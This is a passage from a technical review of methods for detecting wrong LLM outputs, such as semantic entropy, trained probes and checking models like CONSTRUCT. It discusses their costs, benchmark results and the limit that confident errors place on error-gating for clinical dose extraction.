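In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) tried to make embeddings work for short answers by controlling the shape of the groups. Their method attaches the question to each answer, turns the pair into a vector and tries different numbers of groups. It rejects any grouping in which any group's answers lie too far from its central answer. Among the rest, it looks for compact, well-separated groups and stops adding groups when the improvement becomes small. It then computes the entropy as usual, weighting each answer by its token probabilities.

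They tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of questions, drawing ten samples at temperature 1. Their method had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations. Its advantage over entailment-based semantic entropy averaged about 0.005 and never exceeded 0.023, while the reported standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04. They also tuned two settings on labelled answers for each model and question set, which could account for a gain of that size. The results support their more modest claim that embeddings can replace entailment with little loss.

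The results most relevant to doses are those on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where the new method did slightly worse than entailment for three of the four models. The algorithm puts all the answers into one group only if their vectors are practically identical, and otherwise starts with two groups. This is awkward for structured fields, because nine answers of "500 mg" and one of "0.5 g" would normally count as a disagreement unless a parser had converted the units first. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that don't provide them.

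### How many samples, and what they cost

With ten samples, self-consistency moves in steps of 0.1. Entropy also moves in steps, and its smallest non-zero score is 0.33 nats, when nine answers agree and one differs. With five samples, the smallest non-zero entropy is 0.50 nats, and only seven combinations of group sizes are possible, compared with 42 for ten samples.

The strictest threshold accepts an answer only when all the repeated answers agree. If too many of these unanimous answers are wrong, as with the tied doses in the earlier example, no threshold can help. Weighting the answers by token probability gives finer scores when they disagree, but the entropy is always zero when they all agree.

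Unanimous answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model gives a dose a probability of 0.9, ten repeated answers will all state that dose 35% of the time, and five will do so 59% of the time. At a probability of 0.75, ten answers will still all state it about 6% of the time. A model that gives a wrong dose a probability close to 1 will repeat it in nearly every answer.

Studies that measure AUROC give little reason to draw more than a few samples. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) used ten because that is the usual number, but it cites earlier work in which the benefit levelled off after three to five. In *Anchor and Check*, semantic entropy was no better with ten samples than with five. But AUROC measures ranking over the whole range of scores, whereas a gate for doses depends on the lowest scores. Separating a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.99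 requires far more than ten samples, or access to the token probabilities.

Once a team has chosen its threshold, it has to keep the temperature the same. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but the scores still shift with temperature. For example, if a model is choosing between two single-token doses and gives one a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, ten samples will all return that dose 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, they will all return it 55% of the time. A schema can create false agreement in the same way. For the illegible prescription, about nine samples in ten would be "oral".

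Taking ten samples for each of 1,000 doses requires 10,000 extra model calls. The answers are short, but each call may have to process the whole patient record again. One call can fill every field in a form, so longer forms need less compute per field. But an early field can influence later ones in the same call, so some of the variation in a later field may reflect uncertainty about an earlier one.

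Grouping the answers takes extra computation, although a parser adds almost none. According to *HEDGE* (2025), the number of entailment checks grows with the square of the number of answers, while an embedding model processes each answer once. Comparing ten answers with one another in both directions takes 90 checks. Farquhar and colleagues reduced the number of checks by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment-based scores where speed matters.

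### A ceiling on self-consistency

Xue and colleagues asked how much better these methods could get. They observed that semantic entropy and its relatives all start from a table showing how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others, and differ only in how they turn that table into a score. So they trained a neural network on labelled examples to predict errors directly from the table, and used its performance to estimate the best that any such method could do. In tests with three open models and two sets of questions, the best existing method always came close to the network's performance.

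This is only an estimate, since a different network or more training data might do better. The table also came from an entailment model, so it includes any grouping mistakes that model made. Grouping doses and citations with a parser would produce a different table and possibly a higher ceiling. The parser still couldn't separate right from wrong among unanimous answers, because their tables would all be identical.

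To get past the ceiling, Xue and colleagues added a second model, the verifier, and measured how well its answers agreed with the first model's. This helped even when the verifier was the weaker model. To save money, they proposed a two-stage procedure. The detector accepts the result if the first model's answers agree strongly, flags it if they disagree strongly, and sends only the cases in between to the verifier. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the average results were as follows.

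| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of the gain | For 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

The gain is substantial, but keeping nearly all of it requires sending most of the questions to the verifier, so the savings are smaller than one might expect.

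The procedure is also poorly suited to a gate that releases outputs unchecked, because an answer skips the second check if the first model repeats it consistently, and those are the answers that will reach a patient or a court unread. A hospital could instead send the verifier the doses it is about to release and leave the doubtful ones to the pharmacist, who has to read them anyway. That would require more checks by the verifier, since most doses are released, but a disagreement between the two models could then stop a wrong dose that the first model had repeated ten times.

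## Trained probes and checking models as alternatives

Trained probes and checking models can in principle flag a wrong dose that the model repeats ten times, because neither depends on how much the model's answers vary. Unlike an uncertainty score, a probe requires examples of errors. Developers collect thousands of outputs labelled right or wrong and train the probe to tell them apart using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. A checking model is a language model that receives the finished output, usually with the prompt and any source document, and rates how likely the output is to be correct. A gate can also combine either method with an uncertainty score.

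### How a probe scores a dose

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Obeso and colleagues take the hidden state hᵢ of token i from a layer 95% of the way through the model and compute

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b).

Here w · hᵢ multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The constant b is also learned, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −2 becomes 0.12. The result is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. This method, called a linear probe, adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the hidden state anyway.

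The score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens. If the four tokens of "12.5 mg" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the dose scores 0.8. Taking the highest score suits values that go wrong partway through, like the invoice total whose only error was in the cents. But one stray high score is enough to hold a correct entity, and a long citation has more tokens where that can happen.

Training has to produce one high score in the right place. In the false phrase "born in 2002", the label covers every token, although perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, therefore has two parts:

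L = (1 − ω) Σ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

The first sum runs over all tokens, and the second runs over entities, taking the maximum within each one. The label y is 1 for a hallucinated entity and its tokens, and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. The weight cᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 outside, which stops ordinary words from dominating.

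If "born in 2002" is four tokens and the probe gives 0.1 to the first three and 0.9 to "02", the first sum is 7.0 without the factor of 10, and the second is 0.1. Nearly all of the first sum is a penalty for low scores on harmless tokens. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and from only the maximum score by the end, which is the score the detector will use.

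The stronger version of the probe also changes the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers and leaves the original weights fixed. These adapters make errors easier to detect in the hidden states, but the hidden states also determine what the model writes next. With the setting that Obeso and colleagues used in most experiments, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would be parity. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A penalty for departing from the original output probabilities removed the damage and lowered AUROC on long text by only 0.004. A hospital could also let the original model write the dose and then run the adapted copy over it, which would require an extra pass.

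### Results on trivia questions

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three uncertainty scores on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions. Two of the scores, perplexity and token entropy, are calculated for each token, and the highest value becomes the answer's score. A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability. The third score, semantic entropy, is calculated from ten sampled answers, which GPT-4.1 groups by meaning. Recall here is measured at a 10% false positive rate.

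| Score | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Token entropy | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

On the smaller model, token entropy beat both semantic entropy and the linear probe, without sampling or training. On the larger model, it missed almost half the errors. With a base error rate of 5%, that would raise the residual error rate from 0.8% to 2.6%. A larger model normally makes fewer errors, which offsets some of this increase, but a team that upgrades its model can't assume that a simple score like token entropy will keep working.

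The comparison favours the probes, because their training data included trivia answers, 2,000 from the smaller model and 1,000 from the larger. For each model, no question was in both the training and test sets. But the researchers pooled the training answers from all their models without guaranteeing that the sets were separate across models, so a question in the 70B test may have appeared in training with the 8B model's answer. Training on trivia probably doesn't explain most of the result, since linear probes trained only on long text came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia.

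The choice of questions matters more. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only those the model got right every time or wrong every time, with equal numbers of each. This excludes questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as in the sotorasib example, although a gate in a hospital would encounter them too.

### Long text and the quality of the labels

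On long answers to factual prompts, the LoRA probe for the 70B model had an AUROC of 0.90 and the linear probe 0.87, while all three uncertainty scores had an AUROC of 0.71. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training, where the LoRA probe detected 71% of the hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate and no uncertainty score detected more than 26%.

Obeso and colleagues computed semantic entropy for an entity by cutting the text just before it and sampling ten continuations. Prose can continue in many ways, as in the HalluEntity biographies, and this explains part of the probes' lead over semantic entropy. The lead should be smaller on a dose field, where the answer can vary less.

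The labels are a bigger problem. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations, so a true but obscure fact could be labelled a hallucination. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages rewritten from Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The researchers add that real outputs are probably harder to verify than text from Wikipedia.

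Labelling error rates like these do limited damage when a large share of the entities are wrong, as in the text the researchers elicited for training, but they would ruin a dataset with few errors. This labeller would flag about 40 of the 50 wrong doses among the hospital's 1,000, along with 150 correct ones, so about four in five of the doses labelled as errors in the training set would be correct. A hospital would need labels from pharmacists or a trusted dosing table, and at a 5% error rate it would have to check 20,000 doses to collect 1,000 real mistakes.

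### Abstaining on harder questions

The probes did much worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the tested models mostly get wrong. The system stopped and declined to answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The results for Llama-3.3-70B per 1,000 questions are as follows.

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 761 | 191 |
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
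| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |

The probe stopped 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones, and half of the answers it released were still wrong. The likely reasons are that the questions were harder and that doubtful cases, which had been filtered out of the trivia test, were left in. The penalty that protects the model's output, which this version of the probe had, is a less likely reason because it had only slightly reduced detection on long text. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the result, because a detector that catches 95% of errors at a 10% false positive rate, as the LoRA probe did on trivia, would catch at least as many at a 55% rate.

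Obeso and colleagues themselves judge the probes too unreliable for production use and for high-stakes applications.

### Training a probe for another model

A probe depends on one model's hidden states, so a new model needs a new probe, though it may not need new labels. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-Small-24B on its own text and on text from Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. They also found that a probe in one model could score text written by another, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An organisation could therefore use a probe in an open model to check a closed model's output, although all five models in the test were open.

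Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a small transformer network to detect hallucinations from a model's attention weights and the log-probabilities of its most likely tokens, without changing the model itself. On biographies by Mistral 7B, in which 29% of the claims were wrong, the detector had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for claim-conditioned probability, the score that corrects for synonyms. The detector also beat that score in seven other subject areas. But a detector trained for Gemma 2 on Mistral's text did substantially worse than one trained on Gemma's own text, and the researchers recommend new training data for every model.

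The two studies used different models and different inputs, so they don't show which result a third model would give. Relabelling is cheap when a language model does it. Shelmanov and colleagues paid about $100 to have GPT-4o label one model's answers to 3,300 prompts. Labels from pharmacists would cost far more. The detector adds only 5% to the computing time.

### Asking a model how sure it is

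The form of checking that takes the least compute is to ask the model itself. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's own answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination, yes or no. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on trivia and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long text, and the larger model did better. Fine-tuning the models for this task helped only slightly. The activations evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the models' yes-or-no replies.

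*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions column averages eight question sets. Tool calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments, are the closest thing in the benchmark to a filled form.

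| Detector | Questions | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.62–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Probability of "False" when asked about its own answer | 0.68–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Agreement among samples (text similarity) | 0.60–0.73 | 0.67–0.79 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.74–0.81 | 0.86–0.93 |

Stated confidence was unreliable on both tasks. For all four models, the probability the model gave to "False" worked better than its stated confidence, but using it requires access to token probabilities. The trained classifier did best of the five methods, especially on tool calls. Li and colleagues split every dataset into training and test portions, so the classifier could learn from examples of the same task. A hospital would have to label its own forms to get that advantage. Access to hidden states also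 doesn't guarantee good results, since CCS, which also uses them, scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on questions.

The study's lowest AUROCs may be overstated. None in the main results is below 0.50, and more than a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.51. Detection scores with no real signal should produce AUROCs on both sides of 0.50, so the researchers may have reversed the scores that ranked answers the wrong way round. All four models are also small by current standards, and a stronger model's uncertainty may be a better guide to its errors.

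### CONSTRUCT

CONSTRUCT, the method that Goh and Mueller propose, asks a separate model, and asks it five times. Each call supplies the original prompt, the document, the schema and the finished record. The calls run in parallel, with different instructions:

1. Argue why the record might be wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
2. Score each field from 0 to 100, with no more than 50 for a value that cannot be verified.
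3. Rate each field on a five-step scale from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect", which the software converts to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.
4. List the fields that look wrong, then score the whole record from 0 to 100.
5. Weigh the evidence for each field, list the doubtful ones, then score the whole record from 0 to 10.

The software rescales all scores to between 0 and 1. In calls 4 and 5, a listed field gets 0.1 and an unlisted one gets 0.9. A field's final score is the plain average of its scores from calls 2 to 5. A higher score indicates more trust in a field, so a gate holds back the fields with low scores.

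The record's score is the average of five numbers: the overall scores from calls 1, 4 and 5, and the harmonic means of the field scores from calls 2 and 3. For n fields with scores Sᵢ, the harmonic mean is n / Σ(1/Sᵢ), which a single low score pulls down sharply. If three fields of an invoice score 1 and the fourth scores 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.78 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. The effect is weaker in long records, so a gate on a long form should use the individual field scores. With 56 fields, one at 0.1 and the rest at 1, the harmonic mean is 0.86.

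The highest possible field score is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95, which a field gets when all four calls fully accept it. Every correct field in the benchmark examples that Goh and Mueller print scores exactly 0.95. A wrong field that all four calls accept would get the same score, as with the tied doses. The most important number for a gate is therefore the error rate among fields at 0.95, but the study compares rankings instead. Goh and Mueller also say that they aim to detect errors, not to produce calibrated scores, so 0.95 does not mean a 5% chance of error.

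The method ignores any call that takes too long, which keeps it fast but means that the same record could get a different score when the model responds slowly. All five calls also go to the same model, so they can all miss the same errors. Each call is still useful, since removing any one of them lowered the overall AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7% in relative terms. Adding more calls gained less than 1%.

### How well CONSTRUCT found errors

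Goh and Mueller built their benchmark because they found the reference answers in existing ones full of mistakes. It has four datasets:

- financial news, with seven fields such as company, date and amount of money
- messages containing personal data, with 56 possible fields
- insurance claims, with four main fields that each contain several values
- small data tables, where the model has to count or compare

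Five models filled in the records: GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1-mini did all the checking. For all five, CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC on all four datasets at finding records with an error. It also consistently led at finding the wrong fields. The most useful result here is that a small, cheap model could find errors in the output of stronger ones. This makes sense for extraction, because comparing a value with a document in the prompt takes less knowledge than recalling a fact.

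CONSTRUCT's margin over the alternatives is harder to interpret. The main alternative was a judge prompt adapted from one for chatbot answers, which covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. CONSTRUCT's prompts are limited to whether the values are right. Some of its lead may come from this better focus, which a single call could also have. The comparison also leaves out semantic entropy and self-consistency, so it doesn't show whether five checks detect errors better than using a parser to compare five repeated answers.

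At least one dataset, the insurance claims, seems to have only 30 examples, since its reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/30 for records and 1/120 for fields. GPT-5 would then have 21 wrong records and 9 right ones, and an AUROC on so few could easily move by 0.1 through chance. The insurance scores are also coarse because CONSTRUCT scores only the top-level fields. One score covers the policy number, the holder's name and both policy dates, so a low score doesn't show which of them is wrong. A team can avoid this by giving each value its own top-level field.

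Goh and Mueller, who work for the company behind CONSTRUCT, also designed the benchmark and chose the methods it was compared with. Finance and insurance companies they worked with already use CONSTRUCT. The code and data are public, so an outside group could rerun the comparison with a fairer judge prompt and report how many wrong fields get the top score. Until then, the result supports trying the method on one's own forms but only weakly supports releasing fields that nobody has read.

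### What each approach needs

Every approach needs a calibration set. They differ in what else an organisation must supply.

| Approach | Access to the model | Labelled errors for training | Extra model calls per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None | None |
| Repeated answers | Answers only | None | Usually 5 to 10 |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Thousands of labelled outputs | None |
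| LoRA probe | Weights | Thousands of labelled outputs | None, or one pass with the adapted copy |
| Stated confidence | Answers only | None | One |
| CONSTRUCT | Answers only | None | Five |

CONSTRUCT makes five calls per record, whether the record has 4 fields or 50, while using a separate judge for each field takes one call per field. One company told Goh and Mueller that it hit API usage limits when it tried separate judges with more than 50 fields.

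The choice between a probe and a checking model depends mostly on whether there is a source document. A probe doesn't need one, and Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to find errors about the world, so it is a natural candidate for checking citations a model recalls from memory, if the organisation runs an open model. A checking model is best suited to values copied from a source, and every dataset in the CONSTRUCT benchmark supplies the text or table that contains the answer. If a lawyer asks a model to recall a citation, the checker has no document to compare it with and must rely on its own training. The instruction to score unverifiable values no higher than 50 should then limit the scores of both real and invented cases, unless the checker treats the case as known from its training.

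## Wrong answers given with low uncertainty

Suppose a model fills in "500 mg" with probability 0.98 on two patients' forms, but the right dose is 500 mg for one patient and 250 mg for the other. Any score computed from the model's probabilities or its repeated answers will be the same for both forms, because the calculation doesn't depend on which dose is correct. These scores measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. They reveal errors only because models tend to spread it more widely when they are wrong.

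*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that entropy would track the truth only if the training data matched the real world perfectly and the model reproduced the data without bias. Neither condition holds, so a model can make confident errors, which are wrong outputs with low uncertainty scores. For example, it can put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer and repeat it in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

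### How a model comes to repeat a mistake

A misconception common in the training data can become the model's most probable answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If enough people write this, a model that has learned their writing well may repeat it every time.

Other wrong answers were correct when the model learned them. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" when asked who the president of the United States was. Its logit (the raw score that is converted to a probability) was 26 higher for "Joe" than for "Donald". That makes "Joe" about 200 billion times as probable, so no realistic number of samples would reveal any uncertainty. A model could give an outdated drug dose with equally low uncertainty if a regulator lowered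 the dose after the model was trained.

False information in the prompt can also lead a model to give wrong answers with low uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the passages to include plausible false information. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times. With the altered passages, the share of right answers was close to zero for a large number of questions. The models had mostly answered some of these questions correctly without a passage, and their uncertainty stayed low when they switched to wrong answers. The researchers computed uncertainty from logits rather than from the spread of the samples, but answers taken from the same false passage are likely to agree anyway. For example, if a patient's chart contains an old weight, ten sampled dose calculations may all be wrong in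 the same way.

### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be certain and wrong about something it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They asked each question six times and kept those that a model got right every time. Then they asked again with a different prompt, such as one written as a child with a school project, and collected the answers that had become wrong. They discarded 10% to 45% of these apparent errors because the answers might have been correct but in another form.

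One study measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain.

Any imperfect uncertainty score misses some errors, so the range alone doesn't show that these errors differ from other errors. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B answered TriviaQA questions under two prompts, 27% of the errors it made with certainty under either prompt were made with certainty under both, compared with 4% for equally large random selections of errors.

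Those prompts were somewhat artificial, and one contained deliberate typos. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 56 prompts that sounded more natural, which human annotators rated as neutral. With ten of these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly, and to 7% to 11% of such questions in Natural Questions. With all 56, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers had low uncertainty, depending on the model, the question set and the uncertainty measure.

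For Mistral 7B, semantic entropy classed 11% of the errors on TriviaQA and 20% of those on Natural Questions as certain. Given the model's error rates, roughly 0.6% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer and 1.8% of the Natural Questions ones ended as confident errors. The hospital in the earlier example wanted at most 0.1% of its released doses to be wrong. Trivia is a poor guide to the rate on a dosing form. However, different kinds of prompt produced largely different errors in the same model, so rewording a form's instructions may remove some confident errors and introduce others.

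### Unanimous answers that are wrong

Ma and colleagues report that when all of a model's sampled answers to a question have the same meaning, that shared answer is wrong nearly half the time in some datasets. They tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, and their results imply the following error rates for such questions.

| Model | Questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic energy on these answers |
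|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 |

"Nearly half" describes only the first row, but even 14% is a high error rate for a gate that rejects every answer with any disagreement.

Semantic entropy gives all these answers a score of zero, so Ma and colleagues propose semantic energy, which uses the logits. Converting logits to probabilities keeps only the differences between them, so two tokens with logits of 30 and 25 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 10 and 5. Semantic energy averages the negative logits of the tokens in the sampled answers, so it rates the first case as more certain. They concede that the usual training objective doesn't fix the size of the logits, which makes them an imperfect measure.

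The gain is small when the threshold must release most of the right answers. For Qwen3-8B on Chinese SimpleQA, a threshold that releases 95% of the right unanimous answers also releases 80% of the wrong ones, so the error rate among the released answers would fall from 44% to 40%.

Uncertainty-based detection is even less reliable on questions about popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, each with right and wrong answers supplied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models compared. A probe on the models' hidden states reached 0.80 to 0.94.

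That comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage. The probe classified answers that the researchers took from the dataset and fed to the model, rather than answers the model had written. Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so if the researchers scored it on the same pairs, it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its hidden states, so the probe's large advantage is specific to misconceptions.

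### Errors that survive rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested which errors disappear when someone asks the question differently. They tried up to 30 paraphrases of each TriviaQA and SimpleQA question, along with several instructions and sampling settings, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They call an error a confabulation if no variation produces the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues reserve that word for answers that change arbitrarily, so "stable error" is clearer here.

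The researchers sorted the errors twice. The second time, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". The table also shows the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| Type of error | Share of errors, no invitation | Missed | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right under some variation | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
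| Never right, "I don't know" at least once | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |
| Never right, never "I don't know" (stable) | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |

Without the invitation, the detectors missed stable errors about as often as other errors. This is probably because an answer can be wrong under every wording and still vary from sample to sample, and uncertainty scores detect that variation. The invitation removed most such cases from the stable group. The detectors missed half of the few stable errors that remained, but this figure is imprecise because the seven methods differed widely.

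These results suggest two simple changes to a form: permitting "unknown" as a value and varying the wording between samples. When invited to express doubt, the models did so at least once on most questions with stable errors. For the typical error that rewording could correct, 13% of the paraphrases produced the right answer with Llama and 17% with Gemma. If the paraphrases act independently, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 75% to 84% of the time, so the samples would no longer all agree on the wrong answer. Varying the wording could also make the model disagree with itself on correct answers, so a team would have to check how many more of those it holds back.

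### Why a stricter threshold does not remove them

Let c be the share of all outputs that are wrong and have the lowest score the detector can give. As with the tied doses in the earlier example, a threshold that releases any output with that score releases all of these errors too. If the gate's coverage is k, then

residual error rate ≥ c / k ≥ c.

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 1,000 doses are errors of this kind. The residual error rate then can't fall below 1% at any threshold that releases doses. If the hospital tightens the threshold and releases only 800 doses, the minimum rises to 1.25% because those 800 still include the ten errors. If the base error rate is 5%, 50 doses are wrong and the detector can flag at most 40 of them, so its recall can't exceed 80%. A residual error target of 0.1% would allow at most one such error in 1,000 doses.

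Scores with no ties, such as token probabilities, have no hard limit of this kind, because a strict enough threshold could release a single dose, and that dose might be right. But if confident errors are mixed in with the most certain right answers, coverage becomes too small to be useful before the error rate becomes acceptable.

### What a correctness probe adds

Phillips and colleagues measured this limit and tried to lower it. They ran Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA; BioASQ, which has biomedical questions based on research abstracts; and MedicalQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions converted to open ones. For each model and question set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing the threshold and 150 for testing.

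The paper gives a base error rate of about 30%, but that fits only Ministral on trivia. The models were wrong on 50% to 64% of BioASQ questions and 77% to 83% of MedicalQA questions. The 15% floor described earlier comes from Ministral on BioASQ, where about half of answers were wrong before any gate. When the researchers set a stricter target for the entropy-based scores, the actual error rate stayed well above it. Semantic entropy alone brought Llama's error rate on trivia below 15% at useful coverage, so the floor depends on the model and the questions.

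Their remedy was a probe that estimates the probability of a correct answer, p, from the model's hidden state just before it starts to answer. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, combines this with the entropy score u:

risk = σ(w₁u + w₂(1 − p) + b).

Combining the probe with semantic entropy could help because the probe can separate answers with the same entropy. With Qwen on trivia, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero but different probe scores. The two scores were only moderately correlated in all four models (0.34 to 0.54). However, because the probe runs before the model answers, it can predict which questions the model will get wrong but can't detect an error in a particular answer, such as the wrong cents in an invoice total.

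The detailed results are mixed for semantic entropy, the strongest of Phillips and colleagues' entropy-based scores, although they describe the improvements as consistent. The table averages these results over the four models. The calibration gap is the average difference between the target error rate and the error rate measured on the test questions, for targets from 5% to 30%.

| Questions | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC with probe | Calibration gap, semantic entropy | Calibration gap with probe |
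|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Adding the probe improved AUROC in five of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and narrowed the calibration gap in five. Qwen's AUROC rose on all three sets, while Llama's and Ministral's fell on all three. Each combination had only 150 test questions, so many of these differences could be noise.

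The probe helped the mean negative log-likelihood, the score that takes less compute, much more. It raised that score's AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations, and the average on trivia rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the probe alone averaged 0.80 on trivia, so the likelihood score added almost nothing.

The combination did reduce the calibration gap for Ministral on BioASQ, from 0.071 to 0.061 with semantic entropy and from 0.187 to 0.070 with likelihood. But semantic entropy's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, which is another case where AUROC doesn't reflect a gate's performance.

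Phillips and colleagues note that MedicalQA is the exception, where the probe did not reliably improve calibration for semantic entropy. They attribute this to the models' low accuracy, which makes the probe harder to calibrate. For Gemma, the gap with the probe was 0.66, about what the formula gives when the gate releases nothing at any target.

They also caution that they tested only short answers and small models. The regression that combines the scores was trained on the probe's predictions for the probe's own training questions, which makes those predictions look slightly more accurate than they are. When a gate releases no answers, their measure substitutes the base error rate, so results at very strict targets need careful reading.

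### Whether combined signals solve the problem

A probe can lower the limit if it catches some of the errors that entropy misses. If the hospital's 800 doses with the lowest score include the ten confident errors, and a probe flags 70% of those errors and 10% of the correct doses, 3 wrong doses remain among 714. The residual error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, which is still four times the hospital's target. This calculation assumes that the probe detects confident errors as well as it detects others.

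Two studies offer some support for that assumption. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, compared several ways of preventing errors. Methods based on certainty did much worse on errors the model made with high certainty than on errors in general, while probes did only slightly worse. Training a probe with extra examples of these high-certainty errors helped further, but many still got through. Kim and colleagues likewise found that, among uncertainty-based detectors, those that use a model's internal states were the best at catching stable errors.

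Getting a probe to work on new material is harder. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the average AUROC on three other question sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across models. Training on several sets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. A hospital therefore can't assume that a probe trained on trivia will detect a wrong dose given with low uncertainty.

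Some confident errors also can't be detected using only information inside the model. If a regulator lowers a dose after the probe is trained, the probe's training labels will have marked the old dose as correct. A second model trained around the same time may have learned the old dose too. Detecting this error requires an up-to-date source, such as the current drug label.

### Larger and newer models

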